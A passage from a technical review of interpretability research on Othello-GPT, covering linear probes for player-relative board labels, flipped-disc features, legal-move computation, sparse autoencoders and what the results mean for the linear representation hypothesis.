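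In the earlier opening example, Black's move at d3 flips the disc on d4. That disc is "theirs" before and after the move, so $f = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-1 - 1 + 0) = 1$. The disc on e4 goes from "mine" to "theirs", which gives $-\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1 + 0) = 0$. The new disc on d3 gives $-\tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 1 + 1) = 0$. After White's reply at c5, the formula gives 1 only for d5, the only disc White flips.

The formula contains only sums, so a network that stores both boards and the latest move along directions automatically has a linear "flipped" feature. The latest move is easy to read because the residual stream starts as that move's vector, and alfredclwong found that a probe for it was accurate at every layer. Probes for the previous board were almost as accurate as probes for the current one, and alfredclwong wrote a similar sum linking the two boards to the captured squares. The 97.1% may therefore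 reflect a feature that the network stores separately or one that the probe assembles from others.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* offers some evidence that the network's directions for the previous board, the flips and the current board are not all separate. The paper trained a linear probe for the current board after layer 5 (counting from zero), where it was 99.4% accurate. After each square's two probe directions were removed from the residual stream, a new probe trained on what remained was only 33% accurate. If the previous board and the flips had been stored along separate directions, the new probe could have added them up to recover the current board. The 33% is suspiciously low, however, since always answering "empty" would be right on about 47% of squares.

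A controlled comparison shows more directly that the board encoded in the residual stream follows the flips. Cao and colleagues paired each of their 1,000 single-flip moves with another legal move from the same position. The second move and all the discs it flipped had to lie off every line through the disc flipped by the first move. By the update rule, that disc should be "theirs" after the first move and "mine" after the second. The probe's scores for the disc differed by 13.98 logits on average between the two moves, which changes the odds between the two labels by a factor of more than a million.

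### Why the model might keep a record of flips

A program that updates its board after every move would naturally compute flips as an intermediate step. A transformer would need one layer per move to work this way, or about 60 layers for a full game and 31 on alfredclwong's smaller board, where about five layers were enough. Nanda and colleagues called the flipped-square feature unexpected for this reason, but also thought it might be a clue to how the model computes the board.

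A record of flips also lets the model work out who owns a disc without updating the board move by move. A disc belongs to whoever last flipped it or, if nobody has, to whoever placed it. (The four central discs start with fixed owners.) At a later position, the model can therefore find the owner by looking up the latest flip. If that flip happened at move 16, the disc is "theirs" an even number of moves later and "mine" an odd number later, as long as nobody passes. Attention heads that attend to only one player's moves can convert flips to "mine" or "theirs" with fixed weights.

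In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) found signs of such a lookup. Maar proposed that attention heads copy each disc's owner from earlier positions, giving extra weight to moves that flipped the disc. When Maar passed the probe directions through the heads' weights, the "flipped" direction had the largest effect on the owner the heads wrote. For one of these measurements, Maar first made the "flipped" direction perpendicular to the "theirs" direction, which partly addresses the overlap problem.

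In one example, the second layer's heads changed D3 to "mine" in the stream at move 19, possibly because the player about to move had flipped that disc at move 16. Move 19 flipped it back, and the same layer's MLP wrote both "flipped" and "theirs" for D3. Maar traced this to a single neuron. The model thus writes the "flipped" label while computing the current board, and heads at later moves can read it.

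Maar tested the account on 64,000 games by keeping only the parts of the stream along the ownership and "flipped" directions, plus the average stream. The attention layers' output then gave the same owner as their normal output for 81.8% of discs. With the "flipped" direction alone, the figure was 76.8%. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. Maar considers the account a rough approximation. The test left out the direction for newly placed discs.

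The lookup is partly circular, since the model needs a fairly accurate estimate of the board after move 15 to compute which discs move 16 flipped. It may get around this by improving its estimates from layer to layer. Maar observed that at each layer the model's estimate of the board is very accurate up to some point in the game and less accurate after it.

It is less clear how the MLPs detect the flips. Maar sorted neurons by simple rules, each specifying a line, the number of discs to flip along it and the disc at its far end. On each move, Maar kept the activations of neurons whose rule applied and replaced the others with their averages. In most layers, this reproduced the flips no better than averaging every neuron. It did better only in the later layers, where many neurons matched a rule and so kept their activations. Maar took this as mild evidence against such rules, but noted that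 the test covered only one kind of rule and that the code could have had a bug.

A neuron doesn't always have the role its activity suggests. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* examines the four neurons whose activity best matches the condition "G2 was flipped". Two of them write "G2 is theirs" into the residual stream, and the other two do something else connected with G2.

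### Legality as a function of the labels

Written as a logical function of the player-relative labels, the rule for a legal square $s$ is:

$$\text{legal}(s) = \text{empty}(s) \wedge \bigvee_{d}\,\bigvee_{k \ge 1} \big[\text{theirs}(s+d) \wedge \dots \wedge \text{theirs}(s+kd) \wedge \text{mine}(s+(k+1)d)\big]$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", $d$ runs over the eight directions, and $s + kd$ is the square $k$ steps from $s$.

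A weighted sum with a threshold can check a single line of fixed length, but it can't check several lines at once. Suppose that C1 is empty and that the only discs near it are on D2 and E3, along a diagonal, and on C2 and C3, along a straight line. Consider four arrangements:

| D2 | E3 | C2 | C3 | Is C1 legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| theirs | mine | mine | theirs | yes |
| mine | theirs | theirs | mine | yes |
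| theirs | theirs | mine | mine | no |
| mine | mine | theirs | theirs | no |

Each square is "mine" once and "theirs" once in the first two rows, and again in the last two. Any weighted sum of the labels therefore has the same total over the two legal positions as over the two illegal ones. If both legal positions score above some threshold, at least one illegal position does too.

So even a perfect linear board would not make the legal squares linearly readable. The network has to compute them, partly with neurons such as 1393, which detects one line leading to C1. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* predicts the activity of such neurons with decision trees that check up to four facts per prediction. Each fact is the label of a square, whether a move flipped it, or whether it was the square just played. In layer 5 (counting from zero), the trees explain more than 70%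 of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Trees given the probes' readings instead of the true facts did about as well, so the linear features contain most of the information these neurons respond to.

The researchers also tested whether the neurons matter for legality. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two lines that could make it legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They set the neurons for one line to zero and compared positions where that line made the square legal with positions where the other line did. The results below leave out the 12 playable squares around the centre, where the effects were less specific.

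| Effect of silencing one line's neurons | Square legal by that line | Square legal by the other line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the square's score | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Share of cases where its probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons clearly contribute to the line that their trees describe. But in more than 90% of cases, the square kept at least 1% of its original probability, so the model must have other ways of recognising the same legal move.

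The model's output directions also resemble a rough linear version of the rule. alfredclwong found that the direction for playing on A1 overlaps with the directions for "A1 is empty", "B2 is theirs" and "C3 is mine". These labels often accompany a legal move at A1 but don't guarantee one. The overlap may explain why the board probes become slightly less accurate in the last layers. When neurons there raise a legal square's score, they also disturb the board directions that overlap with that square's output direction.

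### How early the legal squares appear

If the model predicts well, the legal squares must be almost linearly readable after the last layer, because the model's final scores are weighted sums of the stream. In a typical position, Nanda observed log probabilities of about −2 for legal squares and about −11 for illegal ones, so a threshold on the score separates them easily. The best threshold may vary a little between positions, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, and because the model rescales the stream before computing the scores. A linear probe for legal squares at this point would mostly confirm that the model predicts legal moves, so probing earlier layers would be more informative.

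Nanda and colleagues applied the output layer directly to the residual stream after each layer and checked whether the top prediction was a legal move. The table also gives the flipped-square scores, assuming that the paper's columns are off by one layer.

| After layer | Top prediction illegal (%) | F1 for flipped squares (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 | 74.8 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 85.8 |
| 3 | 11.2 | 91.6 |
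| 4 | 7.9 | 94.8 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 96.4 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 97.1 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 96.8 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 96.3 |

On an untrained network, the same output layer gives an illegal top prediction 85.6% of the time. Much of the improvement comes in the first layer, where the model already encodes which squares are empty. The error then falls by more than two thirds in the sixth layer and again in the seventh. These two layers contain most of the neurons that detect outflanking.

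The top prediction is a lenient test, but the output layer's directions are fitted to the last layer, so a probe trained on an earlier layer might find more. None of these studies reports such a probe for the legal next squares.

The nearest equivalents are Cao and colleagues' probes for illegal moves, which classify the move just played. They took sequences from 800 games and replaced the last move with an illegal one, so that legal and illegal examples differed only in that move. After layer 5 (counting from zero), the probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe was trained to also identify which rule was broken: playing on an occupied square, failing to outflank anything or moving out of turn. Its accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

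The second probe did worst on moves to occupied squares, with an F1 score of 64%, although the model can distinguish empty squares from filled ones very early. One reason may be that the probe uses the same directions for all 60 squares. For it to work, the network would have to compare its record of filled squares with the move just played and store the result in a direction shared by all squares. Training on legal games would not obviously lead it to do so.

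### Legal moves before the full board

From about move 30, Othello-GPT often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, and this becomes more common towards the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues found this by comparing two layers for each position: the earliest at which the probes got all 64 squares right, and the earliest at which the output layer ranked all the legal squares above the illegal ones. If the model first worked out the board and then derived the legal moves from it, the full board should be correct first.

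They suggest that late in the game the model can use simpler rules that don't need the whole board. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be legal. The model might combine "empty" with features such as whether the square is on the border or surrounded by "my" discs. They also suggest that the early layers might use such rules to make a quick prediction, which later layers refine using the board.

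The choice of measures may explain part of the trend. Getting all 64 squares right is a strict standard. With 99% accuracy per square and independent errors, only 53% of boards would be perfect. But getting all the legal moves right becomes easier as the board fills up. After 10 moves there are 50 empty squares, and if eight are legal, a random choice of eight has less than one chance in 500 million of being right. After 55 moves there are five empty squares, and if four are legal, a random choice of four has one chance in five.

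Nanda and colleagues addressed the first problem by repeating the comparison with two looser standards. One required only 90% of the board to be correct, and the other only the squares that make each legal move possible. The legal moves still often came first. The result under the second standard is especially strong evidence, because that standard leaves out other squares the model needs to rule out illegal moves. Neither version corrects for the smaller number of empty squares.

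The model still uses the board at this stage. The interventions after move 30, described earlier, changed its predictions as expected, so it must use any simpler rules alongside the board.

Other experiments suggest that the model represents the parts of the board that affect the next move more accurately than the rest. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) further trained a network that predicted Othello moves to output the board. The network often recovered only enough of the board to determine the legal next moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) trained an Othello network and found that linear probes were more accurate on squares that affect the next legal moves than on other squares, and that this gap grew with depth.

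Rofin and colleagues repeated the training to find out why the network learns squares that don't affect the next move. They split each update into three parts. The first improves the prediction of the very next move, the second makes the current stream more useful to later positions, and the third comes from training the same weights at other positions. For these squares, the first part had no clear effect (95% interval from −4.69 to 2.74), while the second and third helped (0.55 to 3.05 and 2.93 to 9.91).

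A record of flips could arise in the same way. Once the model has the current board, knowing which discs the latest move flipped does not help it predict the next move, but Maar's results suggest that the model uses that record at later positions. Rofin and colleagues applied their method only to the board labels, so this explanation of the flipped-square feature is untested.

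## Whether the choice of labels makes the result trivial

Linear probe accuracy on Othello-GPT rose from about 75% to 99.6% when researchers changed the labels and left the network the same. If researchers are free to redefine a property until a linear probe can read it, "linearly represented" may describe the labels rather than the network. No failed probe could then count against the claim that networks represent features as directions, because researchers could always try other labels.

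### The objection and the distance example

Taken literally, the objection is right, because a linear probe can always decode some set of labels. For example, we could label a position "high" if its projection onto a random direction in the residual stream is above zero, and "low" otherwise. A linear probe can learn these labels perfectly, even on an untrained network. But the labels come from the activations themselves, so we can't learn anything about Othello from the probe's success.

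"Mine" and "theirs" are safer labels because anyone can compute them from the moves without running the model. Researchers still had some freedom in choosing them. If they could swap "black" and "white" at any of the 59 points in a game where the model makes a prediction, they would have $2^{59}$ possible labellings, including the player-relative one. A sceptic could suspect that they chose that one because it suited the probe.

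Nanda and colleagues raise the problem themselves, with an example that Wattenberg contributed. Imagine a network with a perfect model of the physical world, which computes the gravitational force between two objects. Researchers find a neuron in it whose activation is the square of the distance between the objects. They could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which the network needs because Newton's law divides by it. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

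The choice of label matters less in this example than in Othello. Squared distance rises with distance, so a linear probe for distance would still do well. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a straight-line fit on the squared distance explains 94% of the variation in distance. In Othello, a linear probe trained on the wrong label performs close to chance.

The example also suggests that we can choose between labels by looking at how the rest of the network uses the neuron. Squared distance is the better description if later neurons use it directly, while distance is better if they all take the square root first.

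### Tests that relabelling alone cannot pass

The player-relative rule swaps the colours on all 64 squares at once, depending only on whose turn it is, which leaves little room for tuning. If a labelling swapped the colours at the wrong time in 10% of positions, a probe that reads ownership would misclassify about 10% of discs. The real probe misclassifies fewer than 1%, so hardly any of the other $2^{59}$ labellings would do as well. No one searched through them. Nanda tried the player-relative labelling after studying a neuron, and picking the better of two labellings cannot by itself raise accuracy on discs from about 53% to 99%.

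The probe has separate directions for each square, so researchers could swap "mine" and "theirs" on the dark squares of a checkerboard and get the same accuracy. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that "mine" refers to the same player on every square. Consistent naming is preferable because it gives a simpler account of the rest of the network. With it, one pattern ("theirs" followed by "mine") describes the neurons that detect legal moves along every line. Lee and colleagues' probe shares its label vectors between squares, which makes it less able to fit swapped labels, so swapping the names on random squares should lower its accuracy. This would be easy to test.

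Comparing the trained network with an untrained one rules out labels that a probe can get from the move list alone. Ownership labels fail this test in Brodjian and colleagues' variant with standard placement but no flips. They pass in standard Othello, but nonlinear probes for black and white also do far better on the trained network. The comparison therefore shows only that training added information about the board, not which labels are right.

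Interventions rule out labels that describe the activations but play no part in the model's predictions. They are weaker evidence for "mine" and "theirs" over black and white, because on any single turn, changing a disc from "theirs" to "mine" also changes its colour. Li and colleagues' interventions used a probe for black and white and worked almost as well. However, one fixed vector per square and label works without a change of sign between turns, which does favour "mine" and "theirs". If the "mine" vector pushed the wrong way on one player's turns, about half of the test cases would still average the original 2.72 errors, and the overall average would be near 1.4. The measured average was 0.10. This assumes that the test cases include both players' turns, as a varied set of partial games should.

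Individual neurons provide evidence that depends less on fitting a probe. Neuron 1393 isn't independent confirmation, because the idea for the labels came from it, but a few other neurons also showed a clear pattern only with player-relative labels.

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, looked for such neurons more broadly in an Othello network they had trained. For each square, they counted the neurons whose weights had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the probe's "mine" direction, and found them for squares all over the board. If weights pointed in random directions, fewer than one pairing of neuron and square per layer would pass that threshold. The result shows that neurons use the "mine" directions, but some may also use colour, since the study did not include the same count for black and white.

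Replications rule out the possibility that the labelling just happens to fit one network. Other researchers trained new networks and used the labels the 2023 paper had already fixed, so they could not adjust the labelling rule to suit their results. Their probes still scored above 97%.

### Other ways to label the same board

If every sensible labelling worked, the success of "mine" and "theirs" would mean little, but the algebra of signs predicts that many will fail. As before, a disc's colour is $c = mp$, where $m$ gives its owner and $p$ gives the player about to move.

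Now consider whether a disc still has the colour it had when it first appeared on the board. A person following the game might find this a natural thing to track, because it only changes when someone flips the disc. Let $a$ be $+1$ if the disc first belonged to the player now about to move and $-1$ if it first belonged to the opponent. Its original colour is $ap$, so the label is

$$k = (mp)(ap) = ma$$

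with $+1$ for "same as at first" and $-1$ for "different". Whose turn it is has dropped out, but the label is still an exclusive-or, this time of the present owner and the original one.

In the earlier opening, for example, the disc on d4 starts white, and Black's first move turns it black. White is now about to move, so $a = +1$, $m = -1$ and $k = -1$. After White's reply at c5, Black is about to move, so $a = -1$ and $m = +1$, but their product is still $-1$.

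The table applies the same reasoning to several labellings. It assumes that the model stores $m$, $a$ and $p$ along directions but none of their products.

| Label for an occupied square | As a product | Should a linear probe succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, seen by the player who just moved | $-m$ | Yes |
| Owner, with the names swapped on dark squares | $\pm m$, fixed for each square | Yes |
| Colour | $mp$ | No |
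| Colour the disc had at first | $ap$ | No |
| Whether it still has that colour | $ma$ | No |
| Whether it matches the disc on a neighbouring square $t$ | $m_s m_t$ | No |

Only the row for colour is a measured result. The other rows are based on reasoning, and no published study appears to have tested the label for "still has its original colour". "No" in this table means that the probe should do little better than a simple rule. For the original-colour label, always giving the more common answer would be right at most about 65% of the time. This is because Garg's decoder, which was given who had placed each disc and when, identified the right owner for only 65% of discs, and it could have used the rule that the original owner still owns every disc. A probe might do slightly better than the simple rule by using other clues, since corner discs never flip and new discs have had little time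 to flip.

This label is $+1$ when players have flipped the disc an even number of times, so a probe that succeeded on it would suggest that the network stores the parity of the flips as a separate feature. Whether a disc has *ever* changed colour is probably easier to read, because attention heads can add up records of earlier flips, and a weighted sum can roughly distinguish a total of zero from a larger one, but not odd from even.

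Du and colleagues come closest to testing another labelling. They looked for features that detect stable discs, which neither player can flip for the rest of the game. They labelled 104,000 boards by rule, counting an occupied square as stable if it was a corner, an edge square next to a stable one, or an interior square with eight stable neighbours. Features that tracked this label appeared mostly in layers 2 to 4.

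As Du and colleagues describe it, this rule doesn't depend on the colour of a disc. If Black holds a corner, White holds the edge square next to it and the following edge square is empty, the rule counts White's disc as stable even though Black can flip it by playing on the empty square. The rule also never counts an interior disc as stable, because every interior square has interior neighbours that would have to qualify first. The label depends only on which edge and corner squares are filled, which the network represents very early, so it can't help decide between "mine" and "black". Du and colleagues caution that their "stability" features varied between training runs and might be combinations of simpler features, such as particular edge and corner patterns.

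### Looking for the labels with sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation $x$ from a large dictionary of vectors $d_i$:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

The amounts $f_i(x)$ are zero or positive, $b$ is a fixed vector, and training penalises the autoencoder for using many dictionary vectors at once. Researchers call each $f_i$ a feature and look at the positions where it is active to find out what it detects.

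Early results from sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT were poor. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Robert Huben and others in which, according to its title, the autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT and as many on a chess model. They report that the features they could interpret "typically track properties relative to the player whose turn it is". In chess, for example, a feature would detect "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". The autoencoders had no access to board labels, so this is direct evidence that the player-relative code can emerge without labels that specify it.

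However, their measurements do not test this observation. They used only activations from just before White's moves, to avoid complications from the alternating labels. On those turns "mine" always means "white", so both labellings would give the same scores.

The coverage score is the F1 score of the best single feature for each board property, averaged over all properties. The reconstruction score measures how well the board can be rebuilt from all the features that indicate a property with at least 95% precision.

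| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on Othello-GPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Together, the features recover nearly the whole board, but a single feature seldom matches a single square's label. Cao and colleagues, who used the same scoring code, point out that the maximum coverage is 0.667, because the code divides by 192 properties but leaves out the 64 for empty squares. The coverage of 0.52 may therefore be better than it looks.

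Cao and colleagues also provide a better test of the labels. They scored eight types of autoencoder on "mine" and "theirs", apparently on both players' turns. A feature that detected only colour would be right about "mine" half the time, far below the 95% precision that reconstruction requires. Yet reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 for the worst autoencoder to 0.938 for the best.

A feature could still pass the precision requirement by detecting black discs only on Black's turns. Coverage helps exclude this, because such a feature would miss half of the cases of "mine". The next table gives the expected coverage if every feature were a perfect detector of one kind.

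| What each feature detects | Precision for "mine" | Recall | F1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Colour, on one player's turns only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Owner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The best coverage Cao and colleagues found was near 0.5, more than turn-specific colour features could reach. At least some features therefore seem to detect ownership on both players' turns, though the margin is small.

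Sparse autoencoders thus recover much of the player-relative code without labels, but researchers still have to label the features. Both teams chose the board properties they scored the features against, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on researchers' preconceptions. Someone who interpreted the features only in terms of black and white would see the same inconsistent colours that puzzled Nanda in neuron 1393. An autoencoder also assumes that features lie along directions, so it can help researchers find better labels for a linear code but can't show that the code is linear.

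### Comparing networks with each other

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, use a different unsupervised method, adapted from work that matches the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games and looked for a linear map from one model's final activations to another's. They first trained the map to produce activations that a second network, trained to identify which model an activation came from, would misclassify. They then refined the map with a further procedure. After alignment, the models' activations had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.97 on synthetic games.

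The paper describes its result as up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", but these alignment scores compare models with each other, not with a board. Two models that both stored black and white could align as well as two that both stored "mine" and "theirs", so high similarity might mean that the models share a code, but it doesn't show which code they share.

Even the evidence for a shared code is limited. The models compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and their top prediction on synthetic games was illegal 24% to 38% of the time. The similarity score for BART and Mistral was 0.97 when they were aligned without matched examples, but only 0.79 with them. Matched examples should make alignment easier, so the score may not measure how well the map matches corresponding positions.

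### What to try when a linear probe fails

A linear probe can fail because its label combines two features that the network stores separately. For example, whether a piece is "black" depends on whether it belongs to the player to move and on whose turn it is. The failure therefore doesn't establish that the network lacks the information or stores it nonlinearly. If a nonlinear probe for the same label succeeds on the trained network but fails on an untrained one, that is a sign that the label may combine features in this way.

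Nanda's test with separate probes for each player's turns is a practical way to check whether a label is missing a factor. Researchers can split the data by a variable that might reverse the label's meaning and train a linear probe on each part. If both probes succeed and their directions are nearly opposite, the variable is probably the missing factor, and multiplying the label by it gives a better label. The same method would work for the label "still has its original colour", which means "mine" for discs that first belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" for discs that first belonged to the opponent.

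Researchers still have to guess the variable, but they can test many candidates with little compute, such as the turn, the stage of the game or who placed the disc. The more they try, the greater the risk that one works by chance, so they should test the chosen label on new games and preferably on a newly trained network.

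## What the result did for the linear representation hypothesis

In 2022 Othello-GPT looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features as directions. A year later it was one of the standard examples in favour of the hypothesis. Researchers have meant several things by the hypothesis, and the new labels support some versions more than others.

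### What the hypothesis covers

Nanda and colleagues credit the hypothesis to Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, who studied the vectors that a language model assigns to words in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013). The best-known example from this line of work is

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} \approx \text{queen}$$

The step from "man" to "woman" also leads from "king" to "queen", so a single direction seems to represent gender across many words. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea further back, to 1986 work by Paul Smolensky.

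The modern form treats an activation as a weighted sum of feature vectors:

$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_k d_k$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction for one feature, and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah pointed out that this way of putting it runs two claims together. One is that every feature is one-dimensional, a single direction with a single number attached. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which Olah spells out as two conditions:

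- **Composition as addition.** A network represents two features together by adding their vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling.** The length of the vector gives the feature's intensity, or perhaps the model's confidence in it. If a text is probably about Monday but the reference is ambiguous, the network adds a shorter "Monday" vector.

Olah considers mathematical linearity the deeper claim. If some features need two or three dimensions, most interpretability methods need little change. If features don't add and scale, researchers have to rethink basics such as how to interpret a network's weights.

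Versions of the hypothesis also differ in how many features they cover. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak version, that models represent some features linearly, from a strong version, that they represent all features this way. Nanda's claim that models represent features linearly "in general" falls between the two.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
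|---|---|---|
| Some | Networks store at least some features as directions | Finding no such feature anywhere |
| Most | Directions are the usual format | Many features, in many networks, that no direction captures |
| All | Networks store every feature as a direction | One feature that a network uses and stores another way |

A network could pass or fail any of these whether or not people can make sense of its features. In the comments on the same post, Smith agrees that linearity and interpretability are separate hypotheses. In 2022, for example, Othello-GPT's features seemed easy to interpret (black and white) but nonlinear. In 2023 they turned out to be linear, though less obvious to a human observer.

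This variety of meanings still causes confusion. The speaker in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* calls the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and says researchers have studied at least three distinct things under that name.

### Why Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample

The failure of the linear probe and the success of the nonlinear one would have been weak evidence against the linear representation hypothesis on their own. The evidence became serious because Li and colleagues could also change the model's moves by using the nonlinear probe to edit its activations, which showed that the model was using information the linear probe had missed. Nanda had expected simpler linear features underneath, but he took the edits as moderate evidence that the representation was fundamentally nonlinear.

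The algebra of ownership and turn explains how the edits could work on a linear code. As before, a disc's colour is $c = mp$, where $m$ gives its owner and $p$ the player about to move. If the nonlinear probe computes this product, a small change in the activations changes its answer by

$$\delta c = p\,\delta m + m\,\delta p$$

To turn a black disc white, the editing procedure has to make $\delta c$ negative. It can do this by pushing $m$ towards "theirs" on Black's turns and towards "mine" on White's turns. The factor $p$ sets the right sign each time, so the procedure moves along the ownership direction even if nobody knows that direction exists. Changing $p$ could also turn the disc white, but it would change the colour of every other disc too. By Nanda's description the procedure aimed at a whole board, so changing $p$ would have worked against that target.

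Olah and Martin Wattenberg had already disagreed about whether the model represented the board linearly, according to Nanda, who learned of the discussion only afterwards. Olah had predicted on record that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation. Wattenberg, an author of the 2022 paper, thought the representation itself was nonlinear. He went on to co-write the 2023 paper that found the linear code. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), he and Viégas wrote that an increasing body of evidence supported the linear representation hypothesis.

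### From a prediction to moderate support

The argument from Othello-GPT to the general hypothesis has five steps:

1. Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, because editing that representation changes its moves as the rules require.
2. If networks store the features they use as directions, then some set of directions must contain the board.
3. Linear probes for black and white fail, so the directions must stand for other features, from which a nonlinear probe can compute black and white.
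4. If the code were essentially nonlinear, there would be no reason to expect such features.
5. Nanda found them, and adding one vector was enough to change a square.

Olah's prediction was risky because the evidence at the time pointed the other way. It was also fairly specific, since it implied that the nonlinear probe was doing a calculation that better labels would make unnecessary. But in Nanda's account, Olah did not name the labels. A prediction that some linear code exists is more likely to be right than a prediction that the code is "mine versus theirs". A failed search would not have refuted Olah's prediction either, because someone could always have tried other labels.

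A success like this supports the hypothesis only moderately, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher gives even odds to two views: that 90% of the features networks use are directions, or that only 50% are. Suppose also that a linear probe with everyday labels misses every nonlinear feature and one in ten linear ones. The probe then fails on 19% of features under the first view and 55% under the second, so its failure on Othello-GPT should lower the researcher's confidence in the 90% view from 50% to 26%. Learning that the board is in fact linear raises it to 64%. Most of that rise reverses the earlier drop, and the net gain is about what the researcher would have got from one more linear feature found without an earlier failure.

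Nanda called the result "moderate evidence" for the hypothesis. The paper that followed made the stronger claim that it demonstrates the hypothesis "has real predictive power". Both assessments are consistent with the evidence, since a prediction can succeed impressively in one network without showing how often it would succeed in others. Othello-GPT is a clear positive case for the "some" version of the hypothesis and one of the many cases needed to support the "most" version. It can only remove an apparent counterexample to the "all" version.

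Nanda also listed reasons for caution about larger models. Othello is much simpler than language, has far fewer possible states and has an exact solution. Othello-GPT also probably has more parameters than the task requires, whereas language models always have fewer than they could use. This last difference matters most for how a network encodes features. The board takes up at most about 124 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions, so Othello-GPT has room to give each feature its own direction, but a more crowded network might have to use fewer directions.

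### Why networks might favour directions

Nanda and colleagues offer a brief explanation for linear codes: matrix multiplication makes it easy for each neuron to extract its own selection of linear features. For neuron 1393, which detects one way of making C1 legal, the input weights can simply be the sum of three directions:

$$w = d_{\text{C1 empty}} + d_{\text{D2 theirs}} + d_{\text{E3 mine}}$$

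Multiplying $w$ by the stream adds up the three projections, and the neuron fires when the total is high enough. Another neuron can combine D2 with a different pair of squares in the same way at the same time. If the stream held the owner of D2 in a nonlinear form, an earlier layer would have to decode it first.

This makes linear codes convenient for whatever reads them, but not necessary. A network might use a nonlinear code if space were scarce or if its architecture made decoding easy. Nanda and colleagues leave a complete explanation to future work.

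*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang et al., 2024) later offered theoretical support for the hypothesis, based on a model of language in which hidden binary variables underlie the text. "This disc is mine" is also a binary variable, but the Othello studies do not test whether the theory's assumptions hold for a game in which every move can change many such variables at once. Other work from 2026 traces the geometry of representations to statistics of the training data. On that account, a network can have an orderly arrangement of directions without using the arrangement in its computation.

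### Circles and spokes

The first widely discussed challenge to the hypothesis after the Othello result was about how many dimensions a feature needs. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar dictionary vectors from sparse autoencoders and looked at what each group represented. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in order around one circle and the months around another.

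They then tested whether the models use the circles. One prompt asked, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly, and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. For each day numbered $\alpha$, the researchers trained a linear map from the activations to the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

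They replaced that point with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as well as replacing the whole layer's activation. When they tried points all over the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle.

The result weakens the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. It does not contradict mathematical linearity, and Engels and colleagues agree that the circles are linear in that they lie within a flat, low-dimensional part of the space. A probe for "Monday" still finds a direction, and Olah replied that each point on the circle defines a ray from the centre that acts like a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning.

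Each Othello square also needs two axes, one for the owner and one for "empty", but by one test from Engels and colleagues it is a bundle of simpler features. They count a feature as truly multidimensional only if it doesn't break up into simpler ones, and this test measures the largest share of the feature's points that lie close to a single line. A square has three labels, and a line can always pass through the two most common, which cover at least two thirds of cases. With seven equally common days on a circle, a line can pass through at most two, or 29%. Engels and colleagues also list Othello boards among the evidence for one-dimensional features.

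The circle is now a somewhat weaker exception to the hypothesis. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the arcs between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, as it should if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but for clock times it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same length in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

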